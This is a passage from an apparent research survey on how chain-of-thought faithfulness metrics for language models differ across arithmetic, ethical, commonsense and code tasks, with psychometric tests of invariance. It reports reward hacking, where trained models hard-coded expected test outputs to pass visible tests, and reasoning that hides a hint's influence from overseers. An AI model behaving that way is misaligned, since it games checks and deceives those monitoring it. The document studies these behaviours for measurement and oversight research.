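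Basu and Chakraborty also gave each model the question with just one sentence of its own reasoning. If each commonsense step supports the answer by itself, one sentence should be enough to recover the answer more often in commonsense than in arithmetic. Nemotron-Ultra fits this pattern (28.6% in commonsense against 11.1% in arithmetic), but DeepSeek-V3.2 shows the reverse (63.8% against 93.4%), and Claude Opus shows a smaller difference in the same direction as DeepSeek. For models that are good at arithmetic, the ability to recompute the answer may affect the score more than the loose structure of commonsense reasoning does.

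### Ethical tasks

Ethical questions often have no single correct answer, and a model may be close to indifferent between two options, so its answer can change by chance. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 100 times whether a man or a woman was better qualified for a nursing job, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. At that rate, two independent answers would differ about 38% of the time (2 × 0.74 × 0.26). A researcher who edited the reasoning and drew a new answer would record a score of about 0.38 even if the edit had no effect. For an arithmetic problem that a model gets right 98% of the time, that score would be about 0.04.

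This is a difference in intercept. Always taking the model's most probable answer removes the randomness of sampling, but a small change in wording could still change the answer when two options are almost equally probable.

In the hiring example, GPT-3.5's explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender. When Matton and colleagues swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else alone, the model still chose the woman 70% of the time. Their metric turns this kind of comparison into a number and doesn't require a correct answer. For a question x and a concept C, such as the candidates' ages, they define:

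- causal effect = average of D(answers to x with C changed ‖ answers to x)
- implied effect = probability that an explanation presents C as an influence
- faithfulness on x = correlation between causal and implied effects, across all the concepts in x

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

A correlation ignores overall levels, which helps when comparing domains where explanations mention everything more often with domains where they don't. But this is a weakness when a model lists nearly every consideration nearly every time. In an invented dilemma, three considerations have causal effects of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, and the explanations mention them 100%, 90% and 90% of the time. The correlation is above 0.99, even though 90% of the explanations present a consideration that has no effect as a reason. If the explanations always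 mention all three, the correlation is undefined.

Matton and colleagues stabilise their estimates with a statistical model that pulls each question's score towards the average for its dataset. This is sensible within one dataset, but it makes every score depend partly on the domain average. They tested three models on social-bias and medical questions, but not on moral dilemmas, and found some explanations that hid the influence of social bias and others that misstated which medical evidence had mattered.

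Newer work on dilemmas mostly examines whether the reasons are consistent. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 responses from 13 models to six dilemmas and used a language model to sort them into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The top two stages, which appeal to abstract principles, accounted for 86% of responses, and the average stage only ranged from 5.28 to 5.61 across dilemmas. Some models gave high-stage reasons but made choices more typical of lower stages. If the reasons hardly vary, a judge reading them has little evidence for separating faithful traces from unfaithful ones, so the judge's scores should have a small loading. But Kasat and colleagues didn't change the reasons to see whether the choices followed, so their results don't show whether the reasons influenced the choices.

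The timing of an explanation also seems to matter. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, studied how language models respond to more than 600 trolley problems, in which someone must choose who is harmed. The models tended to appeal to duties when reasoning before the answer and more to consequences when explaining it afterwards. A metric could therefore give different results depending on which text the researcher uses.

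Some scores for moral reasoning are called faithfulness but measure something else. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) scores a trace's faithfulness by averaging a judge's verdicts on whether each switch between ethical frameworks was logically justified. This measures coherence, and a coherent argument may have had no effect on the decision. There is still little evidence on whether moral reasoning drives a model's choices.

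### Code

Researchers can run a program a model has written, which gives them an objective but sometimes crude way to decide whether the answer has changed. Han and colleagues label a program correct if it passes all the public tests for the problem and incorrect otherwise. The answer therefore counts as unchanged if flawed reasoning turns one broken program into a completely different broken program.

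This rule also makes the faithfulness score depend on accuracy. A model might describe a sound algorithm and then make a mistake when writing the program. If the judge labels the reasoning correct, the output counts as unfaithful because the reasoning and the answer disagree. In a multiple-choice task, the model only has to copy a letter, so it has fewer chances to make such a mistake.

The length of a program can also shift scores. The gradient score that Jia and colleagues use is the reasoning's share of the total sensitivity across the question, reasoning and answer. If every token has the same sensitivity, and the question has 100 tokens and the reasoning has 200, the share is 0.66 with a five-token answer and 0.33 with a 300-token program. A long answer lowers all the scores and narrows the differences between them, so both the intercept and the loading should fall.

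Besides using general-purpose scores, Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on two tasks that offered a shortcut. In the arithmetic task, the prompt included a professor's guess that was right 75% of the time. In the code task, models had to repair a program but earned rewards only for passing visible tests, so they could instead write a table of the expected outputs. The models learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but passed only about 32% of the hidden ones.

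Each shortcut needed its own behavioural measure. For arithmetic, Jia and colleagues measured the share of chains of thought that contained the guessed number. For code, they measured the share of table-based solutions whose reasoning also contained the table. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the code measure covers only solutions that used the shortcut, while the arithmetic measure covers every chain. The arithmetic measure also has a high intercept, because the guess was usually right and a model that ignored it and calculated correctly would often write the same number.

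The general-purpose scores were meant to avoid such problems, but two of them had trouble. The probability shift had ranked two models in the wrong order in validation. The second score blocks the answer's access to the question rather than to the reasoning. On code repair, this score depended strongly on how uncertain the model was about its answer, and it didn't rise or fall steadily with that uncertainty. Models are likely to be far less certain about an ethical dilemma than about a sum, so the score could differ between domains for that reason alone.

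The gradient scores were more reliable and, within each task, broadly agreed with the behavioural measures on which training methods did better. However, Jia and colleagues did not test whether a gradient score of 0.6 means the same in arithmetic as in code.

### Accuracy and difficulty

A faithfulness score can closely follow task difficulty. Across the eight tasks that Lanham and colleagues studied in 2023, a reanalysis of their published averages gives a correlation of −0.94 between the truncation score and the model's accuracy without reasoning.

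Part of this relationship is unavoidable. On the easy science questions, where accuracy was 96% with or without reasoning, both answers must have been right, and so identical, at least 92% of the time. In general, if the accuracies with and without reasoning are a₁ and a₀ and each question has one correct answer, then

largest possible share of changed answers = 2 − a₁ − a₀,

or 1 if that is smaller. The limit is 0.08 for the easy science questions, however well the text describes the model's process. For the algebra problems, where the accuracies were 43% and 28%, there is no limit below 1. High accuracy therefore reduces the loading. On very hard questions, a model that guesses will give unstable answers, which raises the intercept.

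Tasks differ in more than difficulty, so comparing them can't isolate its effect. Lanham and colleagues therefore also gave models of several sizes sums of 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers. Within each model size, reasoning changed the answer less often on easier sums. This is better evidence that difficulty itself affects the score, because the domain and question type stayed the same.

The next step came in 2024, when Bentham and colleagues compared answers with and without reasoning for three families of open models. Their unfaithfulness score was the share of answers that stayed the same. Some weak models scored high simply because they preferred a particular letter. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues shuffled the options and calculated

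normalized unfaithfulness = share of answers unchanged by reasoning / share of letters unchanged by shuffling.

The raw score had almost no linear relationship with accuracy across models and tasks (R² = 0.025, where R² is the share of variation that a straight line explains). For the normalized score, R² was 0.74. Bentham and colleagues concluded that the rate at which reasoning changes answers is a doubtful measure of faithfulness.

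Their correction probably created part of this relationship. Suppose two models answer four-option questions, and reasoning never changes their answers. The first always picks A, so shuffling the options doesn't change its letter, and its normalized score is 1/1 = 1. The second always picks the right answer, so after shuffling it picks the same letter a quarter of the time, and its score is 1/0.25 = 4. The accurate model therefore looks four times as unfaithful as the other. With five options it would look five times as unfaithful, so the correction also introduces a new difference between tasks with different numbers of options.

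Later studies complicate the link with accuracy. Han and colleagues found that it was weak and statistically insignificant after controlling for model and task. But controlling for task removes the differences between tasks, so easy domains could still score low because they are easy. In *Breaking the Chain* (2026), models were most accurate on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset, where interventions also revealed the largest shortfall in faithfulness. Models depended most on intermediate steps on RiceChem, the hardest of the four datasets. CRUXEval, where models predict a short program's output, was between them in difficulty. By contrast, human judges in *FaithCoT-Bench* found more unfaithfulness as problems got harder. These studies used different models and datasets, but we'd expect this conflict if interventions and human judges measure different things.

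### Answer options, chain length and redundancy

The number of answer options affects how often a guess happens to match the original answer. Suppose that a share d of answers depend on the reasoning and that the model guesses evenly among m options when it loses the reasoning. Suppose also that it guesses in a share e of cases for unrelated reasons. The expected share of changed answers is

(1 − 1/m) × [e + (1 − e) × d].

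With e set to 0.1, the formula gives these values.

| Answer format | Intercept | Loading | Score if d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Five options | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Open answer | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The metric's intercept and loading both change across tasks. An open-answer arithmetic problem gets twice the score of a yes-or-no ethical question, although the answers depend on the reasoning equally often.

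The number of answer options can also affect which questions a study includes. Han and colleagues only score a question if the flawed reasoning contradicts the model's own conclusion. Since the flawed reasoning argues for a wrong answer, the model's own conclusion was right on nearly all the true-or-false questions they score. With five options, many questions that the model got wrong also qualify, so the averages for the two formats cover different mixes of right and wrong conclusions.

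Errors in extracting a model's answer can also shift the score. On a news-classification task, Basu and Chakraborty first used a program that mistook categories the model had mentioned only in passing for its answer. Correcting the program raised Claude Opus's measured accuracy from 27% to 86% and cut its necessity from 73% to 3.5%. The same error could easily occur with long, discursive answers to ethical questions.

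Longer chains lower some metrics and raise others. A step-removal score is a share of steps, so a chain with exactly one decisive step scores 0.33 if it has three steps and 0.08 if it has 12. The metric's loading shrinks as chains get longer. The effect could be large, since DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 7 steps on GSM8K and 17 on medical questions. The gradient share tends to rise with length. If all tokens are equally sensitive, and the question has 100 tokens and the answer five, the share rises from 0.32 with 50 reasoning tokens to 0.79 with 400. A longer chain also gives a judge more text in which to find an acknowledged hint. Longer chains should therefore mostly raise the intercept for the gradient share and the judge's score.

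Redundancy means that the question or the reasoning offers several ways to reach the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty tested its effect with synthetic questions, 100 of each type. Removing a sentence of reasoning changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time when a review contained a single telling word and 35% of the time when it contained conflicting signals. The rate rose from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and from 18% to 30% for GPT-OSS-120B, but stayed at 99–100% for MiniMax-M2.5. The structure of the question can therefore change the score substantially within one kind of task. Basu and Chakraborty interpret the higher rates as a sign of genuine reasoning. Another possible explanation for the difference is that the model can still read the review, and a single telling word may make the answer obvious.

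They argue that redundancy can't explain the lowest scores, but their argument reverses an inequality. If there are k independent routes to the answer, removing one step disrupts at most one route, so necessity should be at most 1/k. They infer that GPT-5.4, with a necessity of 0.1% on film reviews, would need at least 1,000 routes, which is implausible. The bound actually implies at most 1,000. Two routes are enough for a score of zero, because when a deletion breaks one, the other still leads to the answer. Even modest redundancy could therefore reduce the loading to almost nothing.

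### Whether normalization makes tasks comparable

If tasks put scores on different scales, normalizing the scores is an obvious remedy. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) propose normalized logit difference decay (NLDD) in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupt one reasoning step, cut off everything after it, and measure how much the model's preference for the correct answer falls.

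The metric uses logits, the raw numbers that a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them into probabilities. Let M be the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of its strongest rival, and let S be the average spread of the model's logits on uncorrupted traces. Then

LD = M / S

NLDD = 100 × (LD_clean − LD_corrupt) / |LD_clean|.

Ye and colleagues include S to put different models on one scale. But S divides every term in the second formula, so it cancels:

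NLDD = 100 × (M_clean − M_corrupt) / |M_clean|.

NLDD is therefore the percentage fall in the model's margin. Doubling every logit leaves it unchanged, so the normalization removes differences in scale between tasks and between models, although it may not remove them completely for Gemma-2, which compresses large logits more than small ones. It doesn't remove differences in how the researchers corrupt the reasoning or what kind of answer they ask for. The scores below, in percent, come from 100 traces per task.

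| | Dyck-n | PrOntoQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Matching brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic |
| Steps | 12 | 16 | 8 |
| Corruption | Wrong nesting depth | Altered fact or rule | Wrong calculation |
| Answer scored | A bracket | True or false | First token of a number |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 8.0 | 84.3 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.6 | 20.6 | 96.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 12.4 | −52.5 | 61.5 |

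Arithmetic has the highest score for every model, but it might have even if models relied on their reasoning no more there than in other tasks. Cutting off a chain early often removes the final number from an arithmetic problem, whereas a true-or-false question still has only two possible answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the chain also makes a low score ambiguous, because the model may have hardly relied on the corrupted step, or the steps before it may already have been enough. Other differences could lower arithmetic's score. Its corrupted steps had to pass a stricter model-based test of naturalness, which probably made them subtler. And if a model splits numbers into digits, 180 and 190 start with the same token, so the score might not reflect a wrong answer.

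Gemma ranks first on brackets and last on the other two tasks. If each model's faithfulness were the same on every task, giving each task its own intercept and positive loading couldn't produce this reversal. Either Gemma's dependence on its reasoning varies by task, or the metric works differently for Gemma on different tasks. The bracket score is hard to interpret because the scores are supposed to cover only traces with correct answers, and Gemma's reported accuracy on that task is 0%.

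Ye and colleagues also report that, across tasks, the most influential step comes 70–85% of the way through the chain, but their table of steps gives a wider range, from 63% (step 5 of 8) to 100% (step 16 of 16). The normalization makes the units comparable, but there is little evidence that it makes the scores comparable across tasks.

### Predictions to test

The evidence is strongest for difficulty and redundancy, because researchers have varied both directly. It is weakest for ethical dilemmas and long programs. Each prediction below follows from one of the mechanisms above, and most can be tested by changing the probe or the format while keeping the domain fixed. If a prediction fails, its mechanism probably doesn't explain the difference in scores.

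| Possible cause | Should move | What to change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairing the text (arithmetic) | Loading | After inserting a mistake, ask for the answer at once instead of letting the reasoning continue | The answer changes more often |
| Recalling the answer (commonsense) | Loading | Group questions by accuracy without reasoning | Truncation has its largest loading where accuracy is lowest |
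| Near-indifference (ethical) | Intercept | Redraw answers with the reasoning unchanged, and subtract the share that change | The gap between ethical and arithmetic scores shrinks |
| Long answers (code) | Both | Divide the gradient total for each part by its number of tokens | The reasoning's share in code moves closer to other domains |
| High accuracy | Loading | Add more numbers to the same kind of sum | Truncation changes more answers |
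| Answer options | Both | Offer the same questions with two options and with five | Scores rise by about 60% |
| Chain length | Loading for step removal, intercept for gradient share | Add irrelevant sentences to the same traces | Step-removal scores fall and gradient shares rise |
| Redundancy | Loading | State every intermediate result twice | Step-removal scores fall, but removing all the reasoning has the same effect as before |

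## Checking whether different metrics agree within one task

Comparing faithfulness across domains assumes that the metrics share a common latent variable. If truncation, inserted mistakes and gradient shares all reflect faithfulness, arithmetic traces that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. If the scores don't vary together, they have no common variable in arithmetic, so we can't ask whether it works the same way in ethics. This check is the easiest place to start because it needs data from only one domain.

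When different methods of measuring the same thing give related scores, psychometricians call this convergent evidence. Internal consistency is the degree to which a set of indicators varies together. Its usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) uses to check whether a metric gives consistent results on different subsets of the data. For k indicators on the same scale, with an average correlation of r̄ between pairs,

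alpha = k·r̄ / [1 + (k − 1)·r̄].

### What one latent variable predicts

Here are some invented correlations between four indicators, all measured on the same arithmetic traces.

| | Truncation | Dots | Inserted mistake | Gradient share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Dots | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Inserted mistake | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Gradient share | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

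One latent variable, faithfulness, explains this table perfectly. Faithfulness and all the scores are scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, and the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, the correlation between two indicators is the product of their loadings, so truncation and dots correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. The average correlation is 0.42 and alpha is 0.74.

Now suppose that truncation and dots correlate at 0.75, inserted mistakes and gradient share at 0.72, and the other four pairs at 0.26. The average correlation is still 0.42 and alpha is still 0.74, but one latent variable no longer fits. With one latent variable, we could split the four metrics into two pairs, multiply the correlations within each pair, and get the same product for every split. The correlations in the table pass this test (0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 are all 0.168). In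 the new case, the product is 0.54 for one split and 0.07 for the other two. Two latent variables that correlate at about 0.35 would fit much better. An acceptable alpha therefore doesn't show that the metrics measure one thing.

Metrics can also agree because they share a method. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) scores each edit to the reasoning in three ways, and every pair of scores correlates at 0.67 or more. This agreement supports the scoring, but it doesn't show that the edits themselves are sound, because all three scores rely on the same edits.

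Pooling traces from different domains can also make unrelated metrics look correlated. Suppose two metrics are unrelated within arithmetic and within ethics, but both average two standard deviations higher in arithmetic. Pooling equal numbers of traces from each domain gives a correlation of 0.5, entirely because of the difference between domains. Correlations between averages can also differ from those within a domain. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.048 between a measure of how early models commit to an answer and a measure of whether the written reasoning keeps pace with that commitment. Each of its 56 data points summarizes one model on one benchmark, so the result is weak evidence about whether the measures agree on traces within a benchmark.

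### A precedent from image classifiers

A saliency map shows how much each pixel contributed to an image classifier's output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied reliability tests from psychometrics to the metrics researchers use to judge these maps. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and scored the maps from four saliency methods and a simple edge detector on 10,000 test images.

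Tomsett and colleagues compared three metrics for saliency maps, which rate how relevant each pixel is to an image classifier's output. The first metric alters pixels cumulatively, starting with those the map rates most relevant, and averages the fall in the classifier's output. A larger fall indicates a more faithful map. The second starts with the least relevant pixels, so a smaller fall indicates a more faithful map. The third alters one pixel at a time and correlates the resulting falls with the map's ratings. The correlation between the first and third metrics ranged from 0.00 to 0.34, depending on the saliency method. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics were not, in general, measuring the same quantity.

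Correlations between the two cumulative metrics ranged from 0.11 to 0.77, but these positive values may indicate disagreement. A high score is good on one metric and bad on the other, and Tomsett and colleagues don't mention reversing either. If they didn't, a positive correlation means that maps that score well on one metric tend to score badly on the other. The correlation probably arises because the classifier's output falls quickly on some images whichever pixels change. Chain-of-thought metrics could correlate for the same reason if a model's answers to some questions change easily.

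They also checked whether each metric ranked the saliency methods in the same order from image to image. They measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The highest value was 0.48, below the 0.65 that researchers often treat as the minimum for reliability. These results all come from one classifier, so they show only that such metrics can fail these tests.

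### Training for one metric and measuring the others

If two metrics measure the same thing, training a model to do better on one should also raise the other. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment called FaithMATE. The experiment used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA (science) and LogiQA (logic).

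Four of the six metrics Sun and colleagues used change the reasoning by truncating it, inserting a mistake, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. A fifth, CC-SHAP, compares the input words that matter for the answer with those that matter for the reasoning. The sixth trains the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and records how often forgetting a step changes the answer. For each question, the researchers sampled 40 chains of thought and scored them on one metric. They then trained the model either to imitate the best chain or to prefer it to the worst. CC-SHAP was too slow to train on, so they only measured it.

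| Trained on | Measured on | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Each metric that changes the reasoning | Unlearning | 40 of 48 (83%) |
| Unlearning | The other five, OpenBookQA | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Unlearning | The other five, LogiQA | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| Each metric that changes the reasoning | The other three of that kind, OpenBookQA | 45 of 72 (63%) |
| Each metric that changes the reasoning | The other three of that kind, LogiQA | 51 of 72 (71%) |

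The other scores improved in more than half the cases, which is more than expected by chance, so the metrics have something in common. Surprisingly, gains carried over least often among the four metrics that look most alike. Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because the paraphrasing score is good when the answer stays the same, whereas the other three are good when it changes.

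They also conclude that unlearning is the more dependable training target, but this depends on leaving a Llama model trained by imitation out of the LogiQA count. They excluded it because it did badly on the metrics that change the reasoning. A reanalysis of the published scores shows that this model improved on only one of the five metrics. Including it makes the LogiQA count 24 of 30 and the total 48 of 60, or 80%, slightly below the 83% for transfer in the other direction.

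Transfer is also weaker evidence of agreement than a correlation across traces, because training can raise two metrics' averages by improving different traces. For one model, Sun and colleagues listed the 20 cases with the largest gains on each metric. The unlearning list shared at most three cases with the list for any metric that changes the reasoning. Sun and colleagues also warn that unlearning may not work on mathematics or code, because making a model forget a number or an operator could damage unrelated calculations. This would limit its use for comparing domains.

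### Correlations on a single dataset

A study from September 2026 comes closer to the check described above. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that often correspond to recognisable concepts. They found the features that were active both when the model answered directly and when it answered after reasoning. They then removed those features from the direct run and measured the effect:

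Δp = probability of the answer − probability of the answer without the shared features.

A larger fall counts as more faithful. For Llama-3.1-8B on LogiQA, they compared Δp with existing metrics.

| Compared with | Rank correlation with Δp |
|---|---|
| Metrics that change the reasoning | about 0.10 |
| Unlearning | 0.25 |
| Circuit-based metric (CIE) | 0.30 |

CIE measures how far written reasoning departs from the circuits traced inside the model, so a higher score means less faithful reasoning. Wang and colleagues don't say whether they reversed the score before computing the correlations. If they didn't, the highest correlation in the table is evidence that the two metrics disagree.

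The samples were also small. The published standard deviations and confidence intervals imply about 500 traces for the metrics that change the reasoning, but only about 100 for unlearning and slightly fewer for CIE. With 100 traces, a correlation of 0.25 has a 95% interval from roughly 0.05 to 0.4. Wang and colleagues also kept only questions that the model answered the same way with and without reasoning, which narrows the range of traces and tends to lower correlations.

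They say low correlations should be expected because the metrics measure different dimensions, and that the low correlations confirm Δp adds something new. But a metric made of random numbers would also correlate weakly with everything else.

### Hint tests and incomplete explanations

Neither study included hint tests. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A model's computation is spread over many components, so a few sentences can't describe all of it. A chain of thought could therefore describe part of the process accurately and still omit the hint.

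One study gave three small models hints of three kinds: a professor's suggestion, an answer hidden in metadata, or black squares marking the suggested option. Of the traces in which the model switched to the hinted answer, at least 80% didn't acknowledge the hint. The study flagged these traces and ran two other faithfulness tests on them. A trace passed the first test if replacing its reasoning with dots changed the answer. More than 20% of flagged traces passed in many settings, and 60% passed for Llama-3.2-3B with black squares. On the second test, which used unlearning, at least half of that model's flagged traces passed for every dataset and hint. In larger models, up to 72% of flagged traces passed the dots test.

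We can't tell from these pass rates how strongly the tests are related, because Zaman and Srivastava only tested the flagged traces. If 60% of flagged traces pass the dots test, the two tests are unrelated when 60% of the other traces also pass, and positively related when 90% do. Their unlearning test is also easy to pass, since a chain passes if forgetting any one of its steps changes the answer. If forgetting each step had a 10% chance of changing the answer by accident, 57% of eight-step chains would pass.

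Their judge was also inaccurate. Only 36% of the acknowledgments it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. But the results held when they repeated the two tests on traces that contained none of the hint's words, which largely resolves this concern.

Zaman and Srivastava also show that reasoning can carry some of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. When they gave a model the original question together with the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint, the hinted answer became more likely. The reasoning therefore affected the answer, but this is little reassurance to an overseer looking for hidden influences, because the hint's role is not visible in the text.

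To separate incompleteness from unfaithfulness, they introduce faithful@k, which estimates the chance that at least one of k attempts acknowledges the hint. Suppose n attempts at a question end in the hinted answer and c of them acknowledge the hint. Then

faithful@k = average over questions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random all leave the hint out. With 128 attempts per question, Gemma-3-4B reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for the professor hint, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. For metadata and black squares, the small models' scores hardly rose. Zaman and Srivastava read the steep rise as a sign that the reasoning had been incomplete, and the flat lines as a sign of real unfaithfulness.

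Faithful@k can't distinguish incompleteness from faithfulness that occurs at random. The paper argues that a steady rise fits only incompleteness, but faithful@k can never fall as k grows, and it rises whenever some attempts acknowledge the hint and others don't. The paper also argues that random faithfulness would produce similar growth for every hint, but different base rates are enough to produce one steep line and one shallow one. If 10 of 100 attempts acknowledge a hint, faithful@k goes from 0.10 at k = 1 to 0.84 at k = 16. If only one does, it goes from 0.01 to 0.16. The results do show that the same model, given the same question and hint, sometimes acknowledges the hint and sometimes doesn't, so a single attempt is a noisy measure of how it treats that hint.

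### Distinct properties or one noisy property

Low correlations have two possible explanations. The metrics may measure several distinct properties, or they may measure one property so noisily that the agreement is hard to see. To tell these apart, a researcher needs each metric's reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that isn't noise. If the errors of the two metrics are unrelated,

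correlation without noise = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

In this constructed example, two pairs of metrics have the same observed correlation.

| | Noisy metrics | Reliable metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Reliabilities | 0.35 and 0.30 | 0.80 and 0.80 |
| Observed correlation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Correlation without noise | 0.93 | 0.38 |
| Expected correlation after averaging ten repeats | 0.77 | 0.37 |

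Averaging repeated scores shows that the noisy metrics measure nearly the same thing, but it barely raises the agreement between the reliable metrics, because they measure different things. The repeats have to use the same chain of thought but vary the arbitrary parts of the probe, such as where to cut the text or which mistake to insert. If nothing varies and the model always gives its most probable answer, the metric returns the same number each time and looks perfectly reliable.

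The evidence so far leans towards the metrics measuring different properties. Shanklin and colleagues' proof that two metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders involves no noise, and the conflict between inserted mistakes and paraphrasing has a plausible cause. Δp also gave consistent scores when Wang and colleagues changed the autoencoder's settings on another model, Gemma-2-2B, with the new scores correlating with the old at above 0.8. If we treat 0.8 as Δp's reliability, noise alone could explain a correlation of 0.10 only if the other metric had a reliability of about 0.01. For the correlation of 0.25 with unlearning, the other metric's reliability would have to be about 0.08. But changing the autoencoder tests only one source of noise, so the true reliability of Δp may be lower.

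Until repeated scores settle the question, a researcher who finds low agreement should test each metric separately. Averaging the metrics would hide real differences. For example, if arithmetic scores 0.8 on truncation and 0.2 on hint acknowledgment, and ethics scores the reverse, both tasks average 0.5. A one-factor model would be no better, because its latent variable would mostly reflect whichever metrics were most alike. If the metrics form clear clusters, the researcher can give each cluster its own latent variable.

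A single metric can still supply several indicators. The five cuts in a truncation test could each indicate how much the answer depends on the reasoning, although neighbouring cuts will probably share some errors. If the cuts behave alike in arithmetic and ethics, the researcher can compare this dependence across the two domains, but not how often the reasoning acknowledges hints.

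## Testing whether the metrics work alike across domains

If several indicators share a latent variable within arithmetic and also within ethics, a researcher can test whether they relate to it in the same way in both domains. The usual tool is multi-group confirmatory factor analysis, which fits the straight-line model to every domain at once. For trace i in domain g, the score on indicator j is

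y_ijg = τ_jg + λ_jg × η_ig + ε_ijg,

where τ (tau) is the intercept, λ (lambda) is the loading, η is the trace's faithfulness and ε is the error. Within a domain, faithfulness has mean κ_g (kappa) and variance ψ_g (psi), and the error of indicator j has variance θ_jg (theta). The model then predicts three kinds of statistics:

- mean of indicator j = τ_jg + λ_jg × κ_g
- covariance of indicators j and k = λ_jg × λ_kg × ψ_g
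- variance of indicator j = λ_jg² × ψ_g + θ_jg

An invariance test checks whether τ, λ and θ can be the same in every domain without making these predictions much worse. It leaves κ and ψ free, so faithfulness itself can still differ between domains.

### Four levels of invariance

The test proceeds in steps, each of which keeps the earlier restrictions and adds one.

| Level | Newly held equal | What a failure looks like | What a pass permits |
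|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which indicators go with which latent variable | One latent variable fits arithmetic, but ethics needs two | Moving on to the next step |
| Metric | Loadings | The same rise in faithfulness moves truncation half as far in ethics, while other indicators move equally | Comparing differences and correlations |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Equally faithful traces score higher on truncation in ethics | Comparing average faithfulness |
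| Strict | Error variances | Truncation is noisier in ethics | Comparing raw scores, including against a fixed threshold |

If only metric invariance holds, a researcher can test whether a training method improves faithfulness more in arithmetic than in ethics, because any constant error in the intercepts cancels when they subtract the score before training from the score after it. To test whether a model is more faithful in one domain than the other, they also need the intercepts to match.

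Strict invariance matters to an overseer who flags every trace with a truncation score below 0.2. If the score is noisier in ethics, equally faithful traces will fall below that threshold at different rates in the two domains. *Measurement Invariance Conventions and Reporting* (Putnick and Bornstein, 2016) reviewed published invariance tests and found that most covered the configural, metric and scalar levels, but fewer tested for equal error variances, which strict invariance also requires.

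### Comparing one level with the next

A more restricted model never fits better than the one before it, so the analyst has to decide whether it fits worse by more than chance. The statistic χ² (chi-square) measures how far a model's predicted means and covariances are from the observed ones. Its degrees of freedom, df, are the number of observed statistics minus the number of unknowns. For two neighbouring levels,

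Δχ² = χ² of the restricted model − χ² of the freer model.

If the new restrictions hold, Δχ² will on average equal the degrees of freedom they add. With k indicators and G domains, the metric and scalar steps each add (k − 1)(G − 1), and the strict step adds k(G − 1). Mistakes in this count are common. *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses* reports discrepancies in about a quarter of the articles it covers.

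With enough traces, the χ² test rejects differences too small to matter. Analysts therefore also use two indices that depend less on sample size, the comparative fit index (CFI) and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA):

CFI = 1 − (χ² − df) / (χ²₀ − df₀)

RMSEA = √[G × (χ² − df) / (df × N)]

Here χ²₀ and df₀ come from a baseline model in which the indicators are unrelated, N is the total number of traces, and χ² − df is set to zero if negative. A model that fits well has a CFI near 1 and an RMSEA near 0.

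The most common cut-offs come from *Sensitivity of goodness of fit indexes to lack of measurement invariance* (Chen, 2007), which simulated data with unequal loadings, intercepts or error variances. Chen's rule for adequate samples is to reject a step if the CFI falls by at least 0.010 and the RMSEA rises by at least 0.015. At the metric step, a rise of 0.030 in the standardized root mean square residual can replace the rise in RMSEA. *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance* (Meade, Johnson and Braddy, 2008) proposes a much stricter limit, a fall in CFI of 0.002.

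These rules can disagree about the same data. *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis* (van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues, 2013) reports the following results from its analysis of a four-item questionnaire on a new payment policy, completed by 570 Dutch psychologists and 504 psychiatrists.

| Model | χ² | df | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 12.98 | 4 | 0.992 | 0.065 |
| Metric | 18.61 | 7 | 0.990 | 0.056 |
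| Scalar | 32.03 | 10 | 0.980 | 0.064 |

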